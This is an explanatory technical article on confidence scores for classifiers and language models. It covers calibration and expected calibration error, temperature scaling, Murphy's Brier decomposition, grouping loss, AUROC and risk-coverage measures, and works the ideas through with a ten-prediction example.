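# Confidence scores that let people tell a model's correct predictions from its incorrect ones

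## Confidence, calibration and temperature scaling

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely a single prediction by a machine-learning model is to be correct. The prediction may be a label for a photograph, a diagnosis or an answer to a trivia question. People use these scores to decide when to rely on a model. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car. If the car's network is not confident about whether something is blocking the road, the car should use its other sensors to decide whether to brake. Similarly, a diagnostic network with low confidence should hand the case to a doctor.

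Researchers usually judge confidence scores by their calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy on average. Someone judging a single answer also needs right answers to score higher than wrong ones, a separate property called discrimination.

### Where a confidence score comes from

A prediction is correct when it agrees with the label or reference answer, and the share of correct predictions in a set is its base accuracy. Checking agreement is simple for photographs, but for free-text answers someone has to choose a rule. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) clean up the text, then count an answer as correct if it equals an accepted answer or if either string contains the other.

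In a classifier, the confidence score falls out of the same computation as the prediction. The network assigns each of K possible classes a raw score (a "logit"), which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the raw scores z₁, …, z_K into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$\pi_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The model predicts the class with the largest softmax value, and that value is its confidence. If the raw scores for cat, dog and toad are 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the model predicts "cat" with confidence 0.67.

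A language model writes its answer in tokens (words or pieces of words) and applies softmax to its whole vocabulary at every step. The probabilities of the answer's tokens can then be combined into a confidence score. Kim and Kang use the geometric mean, so that long answers do not score low merely for being long. The score depends a good deal on the text that precedes the answer. When they kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only that text, the average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers.

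Most deployed language models do not expose their token probabilities, according to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), but users can still ask a model to state its confidence as a number. Kim and Kang, for example, ask for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct ...". The replies cluster on a few round values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave exactly 95 in 42% of cases, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 in 68%.

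Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and use the share of replies that agree with its answer as the confidence. If seven of ten replies agree, the confidence is 0.7. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts existing methods for language models into these same families: token probabilities, agreement among samples, and confidence scores that the model generates as text.

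These numbers all lie between 0 and 1, but that alone doesn't make them probabilities of being correct. Whether they behave like probabilities has to be tested on data.

### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration is an old idea from forecasting. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, explain it with rain: on the days when a calibrated forecaster predicts a 60% chance of rain, it rains 60% of the time. For a model, the requirement is that of the predictions with confidence 0.7, 70% are correct, and likewise at every other level. Write ŷ for the prediction, y for the right answer and p̂ for the confidence. Guo and colleagues then define perfect calibration as

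$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

Calibration requires that 70% of the predictions with confidence 0.7 be right, but it doesn't determine which ones. The two commercial models above fail this condition because they are overconfident, meaning that their confidence exceeds their accuracy. GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the questions where it stated 95% confidence, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of those where it stated 100%.

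A test set seldom contains many predictions with exactly the same confidence, so Guo and colleagues group similar values by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into M bins of equal width. For each bin B_m, they compute acc(B_m), the share of its predictions that are correct, and conf(B_m), their average confidence. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. The bars of a calibrated model follow the diagonal, and bars below it indicate overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so readers can't tell whether a wide gap comes from a few predictions or thousands.

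Expected calibration error (ECE) repairs that by weighting each gap by the bin's share of the n predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Naeini and colleagues proposed this estimate in 2015, and it is still the one researchers use most, according to *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025). *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) works through a toy example with nine pictures and five bins. The top bin, from 0.8 to 1, holds three predictions with confidence 0.92, 0.85 and 0.83, and the last two are correct. The bin's accuracy is therefore 0.667, and its average confidence is 0.867. Multiplying the gap of 0.2 by 3/9, the bin's share of the predictions, gives its contribution to the ECE, 0.067. The four predictions between 0.6 and 0.8 add 0.028 and the two between 0.4 and 0.6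 add 0.010, for an ECE of 0.104.

ECE estimates depend on the choice of bins. With ten bins instead of five, the ECE of Pavlovic's nine predictions is 0.176. Real data can show the same dependence when scores pile up on a few values. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, Dai and Wang report an ECE of 0.082 with ten bins of equal width, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins that hold equal numbers of predictions. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* notes that a fixed set of bins gives only a lower bound on the true error, because overconfident and underconfident predictions cancel within a wide bin. Exact ECE, which has no bins and compares confidence with accuracy at each distinct value, is discontinuous. Gopalan and Hu object that changing a forecast from 60% to 59.999% should not change the measured error sharply, as it can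 with ECE. For example, if a model gives every prediction 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, its exact ECE is 0. If the correct predictions move up to 0.601 and the wrong ones down to 0.599, exact ECE jumps to 0.479. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) states that no estimator can reliably recover the squared version of exact ECE from finite data without further assumptions. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a fitted classifier, but the classifier's imperfections bias the estimate. It is less clear how much these problems matter in practice. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) finds that binned ECE closely tracks a smoothed, continuous variant on image classifiers. In image segmentation, *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports that ECE changes little for most methods between 20 and 50 bins, and that the ranking of methods is stable. It seems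 reasonable to believe large differences in ECE and to be wary of small ones, especially where a model uses only a few confidence values.

### Temperature scaling

A 2005 study found that neural networks were well calibrated on two-class problems, but Guo and colleagues found that later networks were not. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the average confidence of a five-layer network of a 1998 design was close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network of a 2016 design was more accurate, but its average confidence far exceeded its accuracy, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.5%.

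Their explanation starts from the training objective, the negative log likelihood. This is the average, over the examples, of −log of the probability that the network gives to the right class. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower this loss further only by becoming more confident. In one of their training runs, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on test data got worse, so the network became more accurate but its probabilities became less reliable. Deeper and wider networks had higher ECE, as did networks with less weight decay (a penalty on large weights), though they don't claim to have proved causation. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, warn that overfitting may be too simple an explanation, because theoretical work on simpler models shows that calibration doesn't steadily improve or worsen as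 models grow. For language models, they cite a different pattern, in which calibration is fairly good after the initial training on text, but step-by-step reasoning and fine-tuning by reinforcement learning each make it worse.

Temperature scaling is the standard correction. It divides every raw score by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

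Setting T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Raising T above 1 makes them more equal and lowers the confidence, which approaches 1/K as T approaches infinity. Lowering T below 1 makes them less equal and raises the confidence, which approaches 1 as T approaches 0. For the raw scores 2, 1 and 0, the confidence in "cat" is 0.67 at T = 1, 0.51 at T = 2 and 0.87 at T = 0.5.

The practitioner fits T after training, with the network's weights frozen, on labelled examples that the network has not trained on. The usual choice is the T that minimises the negative log likelihood on those examples. Mattei and Loureiro prove that this loss is convex in 1/T and has a single best value as long as the network gets at least one of the examples wrong. This makes the search easy, and Guo and colleagues' solver needed only about ten iterations. The common Python library scikit-learn now includes the method.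 If the network makes no mistakes on the held-out examples, which can happen when there are few of them, the loss keeps falling as T goes to 0, and fitting T makes an overconfident model more overconfident. Mattei and Loureiro suggest preventing this by forbidding values of T below 1.

T can also be chosen by criteria other than likelihood. Mattei and Loureiro describe picking the T at which average confidence equals accuracy. Si, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, picked the T with the lowest ECE on their development data. Their question-answering system chooses among as many as 100 candidate answers, each a short stretch of text from one of ten retrieved passages, and they did not use likelihood because several of the candidates may be right, or none.

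Temperature scaling never changes the predicted answer, so it cannot change base accuracy. If cat has a higher raw score than dog, it still does after both are divided by the same positive number T, and softmax preserves that order. Mattei and Loureiro also prove that temperature scaling is the only correction applying a linear formula to the raw scores that never alters a prediction. Matrix scaling, a more flexible related method that mixes the raw scores of different classes, can turn a right answer into a wrong one. This safety is part of temperature scaling's appeal, as are results such as a fall in the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

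Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of temperature scaling for calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro trace it to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same single parameter to test whether probabilities for yes-or-no events vary too much or too little. The "temperature" setting in language models, which makes text more or less random, applies the same formula at each token, but the user sets the value by hand rather than fitting it to labelled data.

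### Ten predictions, scored three ways

A small example helps compare the properties of confidence scores. A model answers ten questions and gets six right, so its accuracy is 0.6. Three scorers each assign a confidence to every answer. Scorer A gives 0.6 to all of them. Scorer B gives 0.8 to five answers, four of them correct, and 0.4 to the other five, two of them correct. Scorer C gives 0.99 to each of the six correct answers and 0.85 to each of the four wrong ones.

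| Scorer | Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0 |
| B | 0.80 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0 |
| B | 0.40 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0 |
| C | 0.99 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.85 | 4 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.85 |

With ten bins of equal width, each row of the table falls into a bin of its own. Scorers A and B have no gap anywhere, so each has an ECE of 0. For scorer C the sum is

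$$\text{ECE}_C = \tfrac{6}{10} \times 0.01 + \tfrac{4}{10} \times 0.85 = 0.006 + 0.340 = 0.346.$$

By this measure A and B are perfect and C is very poor, because its average confidence is 0.934 when only six of the ten answers are correct. Suppose a person sees the ten answers with one scorer's confidence scores and has to decide which to accept without knowing which six are correct. Which scorer would that person want?

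## Why calibrated confidence can fail to separate right from wrong

Scorer C is the most useful of the three if the person using it knows that it gives 0.99 to correct answers and 0.85 to wrong ones. That person can accept the six correct answers and reject the other four. With scorer B, a person who accepts only the answers scored 0.8 gets four correct answers and one wrong one, and rejects two correct answers. With scorer A, the person has no reason to prefer any answer to another, and can only accept all ten, reject all ten or pick at random. But someone who takes C's 0.85 at face value will probably accept all ten answers, and will make the same four errors as someone who saw no scores.

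A scorer can therefore have a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) of zero and still provide no information about which answers are correct, while the scorer with the worst ECE provides the most.

### From averages to single cases

Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, but a person usually has to accept or reject a single answer. Li and Steyvers (2025) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that a model's benchmark accuracy gives people only broad guidance for that decision. To judge an individual prediction, they need signals that vary from case to case, such as confidence scores, explanations and their own sense of how the system behaves.

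Confidence helps people decide which answers to accept only if it differs between correct and incorrect answers. But calibration doesn't require confidence to differ between any two answers. Scorer A is calibrated even though it gives every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) proves that the same method gives any model a calibration error of zero, and *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) illustrates it with the same numbers as scorer A. An oracle that gives 1 to every correct prediction and 0 to every wrong one also has an ECE of 0, as *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) notes. An ECE of 0 alone therefore doesn't distinguish the flat scorer from the oracle.

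Scorer A can still be slightly useful to a person who would be right only half the time unaided. Its score of 0.6 gives them a reason to accept all of the model's answers, which would make them right more often. But they could learn as much from the model's overall accuracy.

Neither calibration nor discrimination guarantees the other, but a scorer can have both. Scorer B has perfect calibration and some discrimination, and the oracle has both in full.

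### How errors cancel inside a bin

Scorer A gives all ten answers the same confidence, which is 0.4 too low for each of the six correct answers and 0.6 too high for each of the four wrong ones. The errors total 2.4 in each direction, so they average to zero. ECE averages the errors within each bin before taking the absolute value, so it is zero too. Narrower bins can't help, because all ten answers would still fall in the same bin.

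This also happens in real systems. Si and colleagues trained a question-answering system on one set of questions and tested it on a different one, HotpotQA, where it got about a quarter of the answers right. Before temperature scaling, its confidence was far too high for most answers. Afterwards, every answer had a confidence between 0.1 and 0.5, and right and wrong answers were mixed in the same bins. For the version of the system that compares candidates across all ten passages, ECE fell from 0.410 to 0.125. Si and colleagues also averaged the gap between confidence and outcome for each prediction, so that overconfidence and underconfidence could not cancel out. This average fell only from 0.547 to 0.403. Giving every answer a confidence equal to the system's accuracy would have lowered it to about 0.374.

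Averaging over many answers can also hide a single error. Suppose that one of 10,000 answers is wrong and has a confidence of 0.999999. It can add at most 1/10,000 to the ECE, yet a calibrated scorer would make such an error only once in a million answers at that confidence. Martin-Maroto and colleagues propose a measure that counts each wrong answer as 1 divided by the chance of error that its confidence implies, counts each correct answer as 0, and averages over all the answers. The measure equals 1 under perfect calibration, but in this example it would be at least 100. They prove that for any N answers that include at least one error, confidence scores can be chosen that keep the ECE below 1/N and make the new measure arbitrarily large.

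However, errors that cancel out don't by themselves make a score bad. Every prediction is either right or wrong, so any confidence strictly between 0 and 1 differs from the outcome, and a score is calibrated when those differences balance out. The criticism of scorer A is valid only if some information could have distinguished the six correct answers from the four wrong ones.

### The Brier score and Murphy's decomposition

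The Brier score, which dates from 1950, measures the error of each prediction separately. Set y to 1 if a prediction is correct and to 0 if it is wrong, and let p be its confidence. The score is the average squared difference over N predictions:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - p_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), by the meteorologist Allan Murphy, splits this score into three terms for calibration, information and the difficulty of the task. Murphy's derivation was long, but the result can be derived with a little algebra.

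Group the predictions by confidence. Suppose that n_k of them have confidence P_k, and that a share a_k of those are correct. Each correct prediction in the group costs (1 − P_k)² and each wrong one costs P_k². The average cost in the group is then

$$a_k(1-P_k)^2 + (1-a_k)P_k^2 = (P_k - a_k)^2 + a_k(1-a_k).$$

On the right, (P_k − a_k)² is the squared calibration gap, and a_k(1 − a_k) is the cost that would remain if the confidence equalled the group's accuracy. Now average that remaining cost over the groups. Write ā for the base accuracy, which is the weighted average of the a_k. The average of a_k² exceeds ā² by the variance of the a_k, so

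$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,a_k(1-a_k) = \bar a(1-\bar a) - \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k-\bar a)^2.$$

Putting the two lines together gives Murphy's decomposition:

$$B = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(P_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite its name, a lower value is better. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies between groups of predictions with different confidence, and a higher value is better. Uncertainty depends only on the base accuracy, which is 0.6 for all three scorers, so their uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

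| Scorer | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.289 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.289 |

For scorer B, accuracy is 0.8 in one half of the answers and 0.4 in the other. Both are 0.2 away from the base accuracy of 0.6, so resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. For scorer C, accuracy is 1 in a group of six and 0 in a group of four, so resolution is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. This is the maximum, because resolution cannot exceed uncertainty, which is also 0.24.

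The Brier score distinguishes A from B, which ECE does not. But it also ranks C last, behind a scorer with no information, because C's penalty for miscalibration is so large. The total Brier score is therefore a poor guide to discrimination, and its separate terms are more informative.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, computes reliability and resolution from three Brier scores: the score of the confidences as issued, the score after replacing each confidence with the accuracy of its group, and the score of a constant forecast equal to the base accuracy. Reliability is the first score minus the second, and resolution is the third minus the second. Scorer C's three scores are 0.289, 0 and 0.24, so correcting its confidences to 1 and 0 would make them perfect. Scorer A's three scores are all 0.24, so correction doesn't improve its confidences. Zhu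 and Ebert, in a guide to checking weather forecasts, conclude that statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. By this reasoning, someone can fix C's confidences later, but no correction based on A's scores alone can make them separate right predictions from wrong ones.

Resolution can look too high in small samples. If every prediction has its own confidence value, each group holds one prediction and its accuracy is 0 or 1. Resolution then equals uncertainty even if the scores are random numbers. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* (Bröcker, 2012) finds more generally that the decomposition is too optimistic about how good a score recalibration could reach. Binning the predictions reduces this problem, but the three terms then add up to the Brier score of the bin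 averages, which usually differs a little from the score of the original confidence. Because C's perfect correction is based on only ten answers, it is an illustration, not an estimate of how the correction would do on new questions.

### Discrimination, resolution, refinement and sharpness

Writers use several terms for the property that scorer A lacks. Li and Steyvers treat "discrimination" and "resolution" as names for what psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, and Yona and colleagues note that some cognitive scientists consider this sensitivity more telling than calibration. The terms overlap, but they don't always mean the same thing.

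Discrimination, as used here, means giving higher scores to correct answers than to wrong ones, but Murphy's resolution doesn't depend on which answers get the higher scores. Suppose scorer C swapped its two values and gave 0.85 to the correct answers and 0.99 to the wrong ones. Its resolution would still be 0.24, since accuracy would still be 1 in one group and 0 in the other. But AUROC, which measures ranking, would fall from 1 to 0, and a person who trusted the higher scores would accept all of the wrong answers and none of the correct ones.

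Refinement compares calibrated scorers by how much information their scores carry. One scorer is more refined than another if its scores are enough to reproduce the other's. Scorer B is more refined than scorer A because replacing each of B's scores with 0.6 reproduces A's, while A's scores aren't enough to reproduce B's. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extends a similar idea to uncalibrated forecasts, calling it "sufficiency", and shows that being better informed in this sense improves the resolution term. Scorer C is better informed than B because its scores can be used to imitate B's. Each answer that C scores 0.99 is given 0.8 with probability 2/3, each answer that C scores 0.85 is given 0.8 with probability 1/4, and every answer not given 0.8 is given 0.4. On average, this puts four correct answers and one wrong one at 0.8, as B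 does.

Scores are sharp when they lie close to 0 or 1, whether or not the predictions are correct. A scorer that gives 1.0 to all ten answers is as sharp as possible but does not separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Sharpness becomes informative once a scorer is calibrated, because predictions with confidence 0.9 are then correct 90% of the time. The variance of a calibrated scorer's confidence equals its resolution. This equality does not hold for an overconfident model, so a spread of high and low scores is not evidence that the model's confidence separates correct predictions from incorrect ones.

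### When the outcome itself is uncertain

A middling score is sometimes the right one. Suppose a model predicts heads for every toss of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Before each toss, nothing indicates whether the prediction will be right. A calibrated scorer therefore gives every prediction 0.6, and its record looks just like scorer A's.

The Brier score handles this case properly. If the true chance of being correct is q, the expected score for confidence p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), by the same algebra as above, and this is lowest at p = q. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Si and colleagues instead base MacroCE, their measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, on the absolute difference between confidence and outcome. They argue that squared error favours middling confidence, which is less useful to someone deciding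 whether an answer is good. But the absolute difference is not a proper scoring rule. For the coin, its expected value is 0.6 − 0.2p, so exaggerating confidence from the correct 0.6 to 1 improves the expected score from 0.48 to 0.40.

This reply seems correct for coins and, to a degree, for weather, but it is weaker for most questions people ask language models, such as a person's birth date. As Matta and colleagues say of such questions, the right answer is fixed and the only uncertainty is in what the model knows. A confidence of 0.6 then reflects the limits of the information behind the score, and a scorer with more information might do better on the same answers.

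*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every answer has confidence 0.8 and 80% are correct, so ECE is zero. The errors all occur on questions where the model confuses minutes with hours, so anyone who looked at the questions could predict every error. The Brier score is 0.16, entirely because the confidence scores don't reflect this difference between questions. If the original confidence had been 0.9, correcting it to 0.8 would have lowered the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16 without helping anyone find the errors.

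If a model is right 80% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.8, it has the same ECE, Brier score and three Murphy terms as a confidence of 0.8 for a coin that comes up as called 80% of the time. None of these measures shows whether the remaining error comes from chance or from missed information.

### Grouping loss

Another way to defend calibration is to accept all this and require a stronger form of it. Matta and colleagues observe that a score can be calibrated on a whole benchmark and badly miscalibrated on part of it. In their proof, that part is the model's wrong answers, where accuracy is zero and any positive confidence is too high. This test is hard to take seriously, because nobody can pick out those answers in advance and even an ideal forecaster of coin tosses would fail it. A better test uses groups that someone can recognise beforehand, such as questions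 about time units. On this defence, confidence that is calibrated within every such group should separate right answers from wrong ones as far as the evidence allows.

Multicalibration means calibration within each of a list of groups, which may overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) describes it as closely tied to accuracy, since the predictor with the lowest possible Brier score gives each case its true probability. However, multicalibration is a much stronger condition than the one ECE tests.

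*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of patients. Because the classifier is calibrated, 60% of them have cancer. But the group could be half patients who all have cancer and half patients of whom only 20% do. The score of 0.6 is wrong for both halves, and a doctor who could tell them apart would treat them very differently.

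The name for this defect is grouping loss. Let S be the confidence, C the accuracy among all predictions with that confidence, and Q the chance that the particular prediction is correct given everything about the input. The expected Brier score is then

$$\underbrace{E[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{E[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{E[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}.$$

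Calibration loss is Murphy's reliability term. Grouping loss and irreducible loss add up to his uncertainty minus resolution, but his formula doesn't separate the two. For the cancer patients, calibration loss is 0. Grouping loss is 0.4² = 0.16, because each half is 0.4 away from 0.6. Irreducible loss is half of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.08. The total is 0.24, the same as for scorer A. Scoring the two halves 1.0 and 0.2 would remove the grouping loss and leave only the irreducible loss of 0.08.

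ECE can't detect grouping loss because it is calculated only from each prediction's confidence and outcome. If a second group of patients each had a true risk of exactly 60%, they would have the same confidence of 0.6 and the same 60% rate of cancer as the first group, so ECE would be 0 for both. Any other measure calculated only from confidence and outcome, including AUROC, would also be the same for both groups. Telling them apart requires other information about the patients.

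Nobody can observe Q directly, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on grouping loss. Within each confidence bin, they use a decision tree to divide the predictions into regions according to the network's internal features, then compare the regions' accuracy on held-out data. Differences between regions reveal grouping loss, but the method misses differences within a region. They tested 15 image classifiers on unusual renderings of familiar objects, such as paintings, toys and tattoos, and found substantial grouping loss in most of them. One network, after recalibration, was calibrated overall but strongly overconfident on some kinds of picture and underconfident on others. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs like those in the training data. A text classifier had grouping loss on topics new to it but no sign of it on familiar ones. A lower bound near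 zero doesn't prove that the loss is absent, but the results suggest that ordinary calibration is a safer guide when the test data resemble the training data.

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and scored each answer by its consistency with repeated answers. Overall, the confidence scores were close to the observed accuracy, but their quality varied between groups. They were satisfactory for American and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people, and better for famous people than for obscure ones. Yet the estimated grouping loss was under 2% of the model's Brier score, probably because grouping loss is an average, so a severe failure in a small group adds little to it. A low overall figure therefore gives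 limited assurance about the scores for people in that group.

Listing the right groups is the hard part of multicalibration. Nationality is an obvious candidate, but questions where a model might confuse minutes with hours are easy to miss until someone has seen the errors. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) try to find such groups automatically by learning which inputs have similar calibration errors. They tested the method on artificial data with three clusters. Where the stated confidence was 0.5, the true chance was about 0.27 in one cluster, 0.5 in another and 0.73 in the third. The errors cancelled, so the overall reliability diagram looked nearly perfect. The method's estimates of the hidden errors had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual errors. Across twelve language models and four benchmarks, they report that some combinations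 of model and benchmark had pronounced hidden regions of over- and underconfidence, while in others the error was much the same for all inputs.

Even a good list of groups has a finest group, and calibration within that group still constrains only an average. If the group contains both right and wrong answers with the same confidence, a person choosing between them has the same problem as with scorer A, unless the remaining differences really are due to chance.

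## Measures of how well confidence ranks predictions

The standard measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) likens AUROC to how often someone would win a bet that the correct prediction has the higher score. AUROC is 0.5 when scores carry no information and 1 when every correct prediction scores above every incorrect one. Below 0.5, incorrect predictions tend to have the higher scores.

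### AUROC for correctness

The ten-question example has six correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. Scorer A gives all ten the same confidence, so every pair is a tie and AUROC is 12/24 = 0.5. Scorer B gives 0.8 to four correct answers and one wrong one, and 0.4 to two correct answers and three wrong ones. The correct answer has the higher score in 4 × 3 = 12 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 2 × 1 = 2, and the other 10 pairs are ties. So

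$$\text{AUROC}_B = \frac{12 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 10}{24} = \frac{17}{24} \approx 0.71.$$

For scorer C, the correct answer has the higher score in all 24 pairs, and AUROC is 1.

The name comes from a curve, and the area under that curve is the same number. As a threshold falls from 1 to 0, the curve plots the share of correct answers with confidence above the threshold against the share of wrong answers above it. Scorer B's curve runs in straight lines from (0, 0) through (1/4, 2/3) to (1, 1), and the area under it is 17/24.

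AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing rescaling leaves it unchanged. Squaring scorer B's confidences, for example, turns 0.8 into 0.64 and 0.4 into 0.16. All 24 comparisons come out the same, but ECE rises from 0 to 0.20. Temperature scaling, which Sarfati and colleagues count among such rescalings, is one only when there are two classes. With three or more, dividing the raw scores by T can occasionally reverse the order of two predictions, because confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes.

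The size of the difference between two scores doesn't affect the ranking either. The mean confidence gap is the average confidence on correct answers minus the average on wrong ones. It is slightly larger for scorer B (0.17) than for scorer C (0.14), even though only C scores every correct answer above every wrong one.

Papers on classifiers often report a different AUROC, which measures how well a model separates the classes. For a cancer test, it is the chance that a random patient with cancer gets a higher predicted probability of cancer than a random patient without it. Psychologists call this the type 1 AUROC and the one for correctness the type 2 AUROC. *The future of metacognition research* describes type 1 as concerning states of the world and type 2 as concerning correct and incorrect trials.

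Type 1 and type 2 AUROC can differ for the same predictions. Suppose a network gives cancer probabilities of 0.97 and 0.95 to two patients who have the disease, and 0.90 and 0.20 to two who don't. Both patients with cancer rank above both without it, so the type 1 AUROC is 1. But the network wrongly predicts cancer for one of the healthy patients, with confidence 0.90. Its three correct predictions have confidence 0.97, 0.95 and 0.80. The error has higher confidence than the last of these, so the type 2 AUROC is only 2/3. From here on, AUROC means type 2 AUROC.

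### Risk-coverage curves

Selective prediction means answering only when confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstaining or deferring to a person. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes.

At a threshold of 0.8, scorer B accepts five of the ten answers. Four of those are correct, so its selective risk is 0.2. Scorer C accepts six answers at a threshold of 0.9, all of them correct. At full coverage, both scorers have a risk of 0.4. Picking at random among scorer A's answers gives an expected risk of 0.4 at any coverage. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses this constant risk as its baseline.

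With a useful confidence score, accuracy rises as coverage falls, but accuracy can also drop. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 answered 85.3% of 524 test items correctly, but only 11.3% of the tenth in which it expressed the most confidence. The AUROC for its confidence scores was 0.031.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) condenses the curve into one number. Sort the N predictions from most to least confident and let R_k be the share of errors among the first k. Then

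$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k,$$

and lower values are better. Ties need care here. If a program sorts scorer A's ten equal scores in whatever order they sit in the file, AURC can be anything from 0.113, with all the correct answers first, to 0.738, with all the errors first. *ShiftGuard* (2026) avoids this by using the expected risk under a random order within each tied group. Computed that way, AURC is 0.400 for scorer A, 0.271 for B and 0.113 for C. Even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero, since at full coverage the system must accept the four wrong answers too.

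### From AUROC to AURC, and from AURC to AUGRC

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) recommended AURC in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* because a method can score higher on AUROC by making the model worse. Many methods of producing confidence also change the model's predictions, and AUROC goes up if those changes add errors that are easy to spot.

This happens with scorer B if one of its two correct answers at 0.4 becomes wrong and its confidence drops to 0.1. Accuracy falls from 0.6 to 0.5, but AUROC rises from 0.71 to 0.82 because the new error has lower confidence than all five remaining correct answers. AURC worsens from 0.271 to 0.300.

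Jaeger and colleagues found a real case of this conflict. They compared ConfidNet, which trains an addition to the classifier to estimate the probability of the right class, with a simpler method that averages 50 runs of the network with random parts switched off. ConfidNet had a higher AUROC on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs, but the simpler method made the classifier more accurate. On CIFAR-100 the simpler method's AURC was 0.067 against ConfidNet's 0.073 (lower is better), and on CIFAR-10 it was also slightly lower. Across all their tests, which included corrupted images and unfamiliar kinds of object, no newer method consistently beat the plain softmax confidence.

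Two years later, three of the same four researchers co-wrote *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), which criticizes AURC for giving too much weight to errors with very high confidence. An error at rank r adds 1/k to R_k for every k from r to N. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) expresses the resulting weights as partial sums of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on. Among 10,000 predictions, an error at rank 1 counts about 14 times as much as one in the middle.

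As a result, AURC can rank two scorers in the opposite order to AUROC even when accuracy is the same. Suppose two new scorers rank the ten answers with no ties. The first puts the four errors in places 1, 8, 9 and 10, and the second puts them in places 5 to 8. The first has the higher AUROC, 0.75 against 0.67, but the second is much better by AURC, 0.231 against 0.358 (lower is better).
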